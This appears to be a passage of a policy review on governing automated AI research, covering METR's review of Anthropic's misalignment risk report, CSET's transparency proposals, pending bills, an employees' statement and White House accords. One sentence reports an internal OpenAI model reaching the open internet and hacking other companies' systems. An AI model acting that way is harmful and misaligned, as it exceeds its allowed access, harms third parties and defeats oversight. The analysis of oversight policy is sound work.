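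Companies have also begun to assess these dangers in public, and outsiders review some of the assessments. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers catastrophic risks from misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated R&D, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's earlier claim that the risk from automated R&D was very low, and it expected the company to revise its public report.

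METR reviewed the misalignment section in October, and its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. But METR based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

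If the risk is low only because models have limited abilities, it may not stay low as they improve. If AI speeds up its own development, Anthropic will have less time to find a better reason to be confident that the risk is low.

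## What did the reports ask governments to do, and what followed?

In both 2023 and 2025, workshop participants mostly wanted governments to learn more about frontier AI before writing detailed rules for it. In 2023 they wanted officials to know which dangerous abilities new models had, and in 2025, how far companies had automated their own research.

### Three groups of levers

CSET sorted the 2023 roundtable's proposals into three groups. To create visibility, governments would encourage or perhaps require companies to test their models and report dangerous capabilities. Companies would also report "real-world threat intelligence", which presumably means evidence of how people misuse their systems. To define best practice, governments would help standardise how companies test AI during development. To incentivise and enforce good behaviour, they could make testing a condition of government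 contracts or set up industry certificates for frontier systems. They could also reduce liability for companies that disclose problems responsibly, although this might give companies slightly less reason to prevent them.

All of this required expertise that was concentrated in companies. Officials can't sensibly make a test a condition of a contract without knowing whether the test is any good. In its short summary, CSET therefore put spreading knowledge first, especially into government, and wanted AI specialists to work with experts in fields such as national security. Outside testing organisations could help, but governments would still need their own staff. CSET also wanted developers to have clear procedures for warning the authorities and one another if they discovered a dangerous capability.

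### Why a registry seemed easier than licences

That summer, CSET held workshops with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) on the narrower question of how a law on frontier AI might work. Toner and Timothy Fist, then a fellow at CNAS, published their own conclusions and did not claim to speak for the participants, who included both supporters and sceptics of regulation. Staff from Microsoft and OpenAI were technical contributors.

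Such a law has to specify which models it covers. One possible test is *training compute*, the amount of computation used to train a model. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and regulators can measure and verify compute fairly easily. The most compute-intensive models of 2023 cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a high threshold would exempt small developers.

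Toner and Fist doubted that a compute threshold would be enough in the long run. New methods might achieve the same abilities with less computation. If efficiency doubles every six months, as Eth and Davidson estimated, a model built two years from now could match one just above today's threshold with a sixteenth of the computation. Automated AI research could make a fixed threshold outdated even sooner.

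A threshold also gives companies a reason to report their activity in ways that keep them under it. US financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, and many people and businesses have responded by splitting large payments into smaller ones. An AI developer might similarly describe one long training run as two shorter ones. Workshop participants suggested adding other criteria, such as a model's test scores, its cost, its energy use, or how widely people use it. Toner and Fist thought the regulator would need the power to update whatever criteria the law used.

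*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, discussed licensing frontier models as one option. Toner and Fist thought it was too early to require a licence to train a model, because there were no mature methods for managing the risks, agencies lacked expertise, and a heavy burden might push developers to build systems just outside the rules. An official who refuses a licence needs to be able to describe a safe model, and in 2023 nobody could do this with much confidence.

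A registry requires less of the regulator. Under a proposal from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, people could legally use, buy or sell a large model only if its developer had registered it. Toner and Fist suggested that developers report the training compute, key facts about the data and design, test results, and their security and risk-management practices. The regulator would decide how much of this to publish. Running the registry would give an agency experience, which Toner and Fist compared to a "seed crystal" from which more regulatory capacity could grow.

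A registry would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. This one would also have missed most of what CSET later wanted to know, because its entries describe models and the 2026 report is mainly about how companies use them. For example, a registered model's test scores don't show whether a company is using it to run experiments.

Toner and Fist thought rules against model theft were closer to ready, because standards from other kinds of software already applied. They thought external audits, whistleblower protection and sharing information about incidents deserved further study. Companies that rent out very large amounts of computing power could also check who their customers are, as banks do.

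Part of this soon became US policy. According to CGTN (2026), President Biden's 2023 executive order required AI companies to share safety test results with the government. This fits both the roundtable's advice and the CNAS workshops. But *Frontier AI Regulation* had also called for reporting requirements, so the timing is poor evidence that CSET was responsible. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in 2025.

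### What the 2026 report offered

Toner and colleagues write that the 2025 workshop "did not settle on strong policy recommendations" because participants were uncertain about where automation would lead. They instead list options, with the most detail on transparency, which interested participants most. The closest thing in the report to a main request is better access to indicators of AI R&D automation.

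Outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish, and Toner and colleagues give three reasons why that information is incomplete. Companies have little incentive to spend money collecting information that is harder to measure than a coding score. Some of what they do collect would help competitors. They may also publish selectively, for instance to support a story that attracts investors. Selective publication is a particular problem for this subject because evidence that a company's AI is speeding up the company's own research attracts investors and alarms regulators.

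Disclosure could be voluntary or mandatory, and companies could report to the government or to the public. Toner and colleagues suggest that companies might give sensitive details to the government and a more general account to everyone else. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, already has voluntary technical partnerships with companies. If these proved too weak, the government might use existing powers such as the Defense Production Act to require private reports, or Congress could create new powers. Participants generally favoured more transparency but disagreed about how much disclosure should be mandatory and how much should be public.

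### Could a legal duty reduce what companies share?

Some participants with government experience praised frontier companies' willingness to share information with agencies. Strict reporting requirements might make companies less open. Suppose a company's researchers now tell an agency informally that AI agents run a third of its experiments. If the law required the company to report that figure every quarter, its lawyers would want to decide what counts as an experiment, and they might tell the researchers to say nothing beyond the official number.

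A law could also lock in the wrong measure. In 2025, legislators might well have chosen the share of code that AI writes. By late 2026, AI was writing most of Google's new code, but the company still reported no significant acceleration in its research overall. Officials who talk to companies informally can change their questions as soon as they stop being useful.

This is a serious objection to detailed legal duties, but the evidence for it is limited. Even when a company is willing to talk, officials usually can't tell what it has left out. Informal sharing also excludes legislators, outside researchers and any agency without the right contacts, and it can end when a company's leadership or the government changes. A law that required companies to report a few basic indicators and left the rest to informal sharing would reduce both problems. Toner and colleagues advise policymakers only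 to weigh the drawbacks and to use softer methods where possible, such as informal requests and invited testimony.

Whistleblowers could provide information that neither method brings out, such as evidence of a hidden crisis, though they are a poor source of regular data. Most existing protections cover employees who report illegal conduct. If no law limits how far a company may automate its research, an employee who thinks it has gone dangerously far may have nothing illegal to report. Toner and colleagues therefore suggest protections designed for employees of frontier AI companies, which they expect to matter most in extreme scenarios.

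### Measures beyond transparency

Most of the risk from automated research would begin with *internal deployment*, a company's use of a model within the company. Toner and colleagues want companies to develop good practice for managing internal deployment and someone to oversee those companies. They also ask legislators to decide deliberately whether their rules cover it. The EU's AI Act, for example, may not cover a model that a company uses only internally and only outside the EU.

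Other measures would help society withstand advanced AI wherever it came from. Governments could strengthen defences against cyberattacks, prepare for upheaval in the labour market and write "break-glass" plans for a sudden jump in capabilities. Toner and colleagues call these low-regret policies because they would be useful even if AI research never accelerated much. That description fits better cyber defence well, but a detailed plan for mass unemployment would be less useful if the unemployment never came, though it would probably not cost much to write.

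Computing power would matter more if AI did the research, because a company with more chips could run more AI researchers than a rival whose AI researchers were equally good. Toner and colleagues write that controls on chips could let the US and its allies slow competitors' automation of AI research. How well this would work depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments, which is unresolved. The controls would not slow the leading American companies, whose secret progress is the report's main example of strategic surprise. They might give those companies more time to be careful, but nothing would require the companies to use it that way.

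Disclosure laws in the US and allied countries can't cover every foreign company. Toner and colleagues suggest that governments consider using their intelligence agencies to learn about automation at companies outside their jurisdiction, especially those that don't take part in voluntary schemes. The suggestion is unusually direct for a report that avoids strong recommendations, although it suits CSET's readership of security officials.

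*Open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run, have tended to follow closely behind the best closed models, so outside researchers can study systems not much weaker than the leading ones. Secret automated research could also widen this gap, and Toner and colleagues warn that policies that assume a small gap might then fail. For example, officials who used open models to judge what was coming next would be looking at systems well behind those already in use inside companies.

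### How the press and officials received it

CSET gave the report to Axios before publication, and Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) described it as "shared exclusively with Axios". According to CSET's *AI could soon improve on its own* (2026), the report also featured in the lead item of an Axios newsletter on 27 January. Axios correctly reported that policymakers lacked reliable information, that CSET suggested better transparency, and that badly designed mandates could backfire.

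Axios's account of the dispute over forecasts was less accurate, and would have led readers to mistake one side's forecast for CSET's finding. It described companies' use of AI in research as "a sign that fully automated AI research and development is on the way". Toner and colleagues attribute that view to "some observers" and say others see the same tools as a mundane extension of existing software. Axios also presented recursive self-improvement as models that "learn as they go", which is one ability that might help automate research, not the automation itself.

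TIME consulted Helen Toner for an article on the race to automate AI research, according to CSET's *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (2026). This shows that journalists treated her as an authority on the subject, but not that the report influenced policy. A citation in an official document would be better evidence, but none has been found. Toner's testimony to a Senate committee in April 2026 gave her a direct route to legislators, but it doesn't show that any official relied on her report.

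### California and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI were in place before CSET published its 2026 report, so they can't have resulted from it. In the report, Toner and colleagues conclude that these measures do little to reveal the indicators.

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, sets out policies for automated research in more detail. It explains that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier companies to publish their safety frameworks, which must cover models in internal use. Neither law requires a company to disclose anything specific to automated research, so a company could comply fully without revealing how many of its experiments are designed by AI.

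SB 53 does more for whistleblowers, protecting employees who reasonably believe that their company's activities create a catastrophic danger or break the law. Those activities could include some automated research. This is close to the protection Toner and colleagues wanted, and they cite it as an example.

According to the Institute for Progress, neither state law would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face, in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems.

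The Institute for Progress lists three bills in Congress that would go further. One, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Another, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, from 2025, would protect people who report security flaws in AI or dangers it poses to the public.

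The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, comes closest to CSET's main request. It would require companies to report an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could "materially accelerate or automate" the development of advanced AI. It would be useful for the government to learn that a company had passed this milestone, but because incident reports are triggered by events, it would still lack the regular measurements that might show the milestone approaching.

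### The employees' statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who also signed, reproduces the full text in his newsletter, *Import AI 467*.

The signatories write that leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", and that capabilities might then grow too fast for people to understand or control. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they want governments to prepare the means of slowing down but do not call for a slowdown now. Nolan (2026)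 likewise describes tools for use if they become necessary, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

Their reason for involving governments is competition between AI companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Two companies might both prefer to slow down together, but if only one slows, it loses customers and staff to the other. Each does better by keeping going whatever the other does, so neither slows down.

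Information can change this, but not always for the better. *Racing to Ruin*, a paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia University that Clark summarises in *Import AI 468*, models two companies whose technology becomes more likely to cause a disaster as they scale it up. A disaster would permanently wipe out both companies' profits. If trust is low, they race until the disaster happens. At intermediate levels of trust, they may both stop at once or both race until the disaster happens.

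If each company can quickly see whether the other has stopped, stopping first becomes less risky, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow. But each also loses less by waiting to see what the other does. More transparency can therefore undermine an early halt at first, then restore it once detection is fast enough. In this simplified model, a small increase in disclosure could be worse for coordination than no increase. CSET's indicators therefore have a second use, since companies or countries that agreed to slow down would need to know whether the others were doing so.

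The statement contains no indicators and gives no date, measurement or threshold. In CSET's terms, it is closest to a large collection of researchers' impressions, with senior signatories. It is still notable evidence of concern because many of the signatories have seen systems that outsiders haven't.

Its text does not refer to CSET. The signatories share CSET's worry that people would have less understanding and less time, but employees of these companies probably did not need to learn of it from a think tank. The resemblance more likely comes from a debate that both drew on.

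In September, during the UN General Assembly, The Future Society and other organisations went further than the reports and urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, according to AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026).

### The 23 recommendations

CSET's report most clearly influenced the Institute for Progress's paper of 6 August 2026, in which Fist and colleagues responded to the employees' statement. They cite CSET's report for the observation that each new generation of models takes over more research tasks, and for its account of the risks of weaker oversight. They say the list of information they want companies to publish builds "on the findings of CSET" and of the Elasticity Institute.

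That list includes nearly all of CSET's 14 indicators, often in similar terms. It adds several others, such as incidents arising from automated research, the data companies train on and how much different methods contribute to progress relative to one another. But this influence was among people who already knew one another. Saif Khan, a lead author, had co-organised CSET's workshop, and Fist had written up the 2023 workshops with Toner. The paper is therefore better evidence that CSET's ideas developed into more detailed policy than that they persuaded anyone new.

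The Institute for Progress takes a position on the question CSET left unresolved, recommending that companies publish the indicators voluntarily and opposing a law that would require it. It says legal disclosure duties should instead cover risk management, incidents and the documents that describe how a model ought to behave, and that whistleblowers should be protected. It argues that most industry-wide technical measures would reveal little that competitors don't already know, and that the public interest in each company's automation outweighs commercial concerns. It points out that companies used to be more open, as OpenAI was when it published details of GPT-3's design and training data in 2020.

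These are good reasons for companies to publish, but they support a legal requirement just as well. The Institute for Progress notes that companies now disclose most of this information in a limited way or not at all. It hopes that employees will press their leaders to change this and that industry bodies will set new norms. Companies that left out the most informative indicators would still face no penalty.

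The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it place staff inside frontier companies. CAISI staff could then observe major research projects and internal deployments directly, and would depend less on what a company chose to write down. Outside researchers would learn less from this arrangement than from publication, and it would still require the companies' cooperation.

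Fist and colleagues also try to define "pacing". Experts would decide which kinds of automated research are too dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to safety research, defences against AI or wider use of existing models. AI could still improve much faster than it does today. CAISI would write the guidelines, with input from companies and outside evaluators, and nobody would have to commit to them yet. The proposal adds a trigger, which CSET's report did not propose, but leaves the hardest part, setting the thresholds, to CAISI.

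Six recommendations concern ways to verify that companies or countries are keeping an agreement, including test sites for hardware and a data centre that outsiders could fully verify. Others expand on CSET's remaining options by proposing tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines, and more intelligence work on Chinese AI companies. The Institute for Progress also wants talks with China on managing rapid progress. These aims conflict to some extent, since spying on a rival and restricting its access to chips make trust harder to build. The paper responds that a larger American lead would provide time and leverage.

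Clark welcomed the recommendations in *Import AI 468*. He compared AI development to a car with an accelerator, no brake and few instruments, and thought proposals like these would supply some of the missing parts. His support suggests that at least one AI company founder is open to the ideas, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to any of them.

### A private review process and a public accord

In a June 2026 executive order, the Trump administration told agencies to set up a clearinghouse with industry for finding and fixing software flaws, according to CGTN. CSET had suggested this kind of resilience measure, but many others had also advocated cyber defence, so the similarity is weak evidence of CSET's influence.

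The order also led to a voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models. Leading companies agreed to it at a White House meeting in August, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the administration kept the text from the public. In September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish the text.

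Reviews of this kind give officials an early look at models, which was a main aim of the 2023 roundtable. Outsiders can't tell whether officials also ask how much research those models do. The framework therefore gives the government some visibility and outsiders almost none. The informal sharing that some participants praised in 2025 has the same drawback.

On 29 September 2026 the White House published an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe the commitments as voluntary. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White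 House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company should have | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Staff of its own who check how safe its models are | December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| An announced plan, with dates, for technical safeguards | December 2026 |
| Basic company standards for those safeguards | January 2027 |
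| A compliance review by independent board members (a goal rather than a firm promise) | January 2027 |

The accord's signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. External auditors are closer to what CSET's participants wanted in 2023 than to the requests of 2026. But the roundtable wanted governments to be able to describe and carry out tests themselves, so that companies and their contractors would not be the only judges. Tom Wheeler argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord fails on this point, leaving companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

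None of the five commitments mentions automated research or requires a company to publish an indicator of it. An auditor could still learn a lot if a company let it examine internal deployment, including how much work AI does without human review and how often that work goes wrong. Stan notes that the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish.
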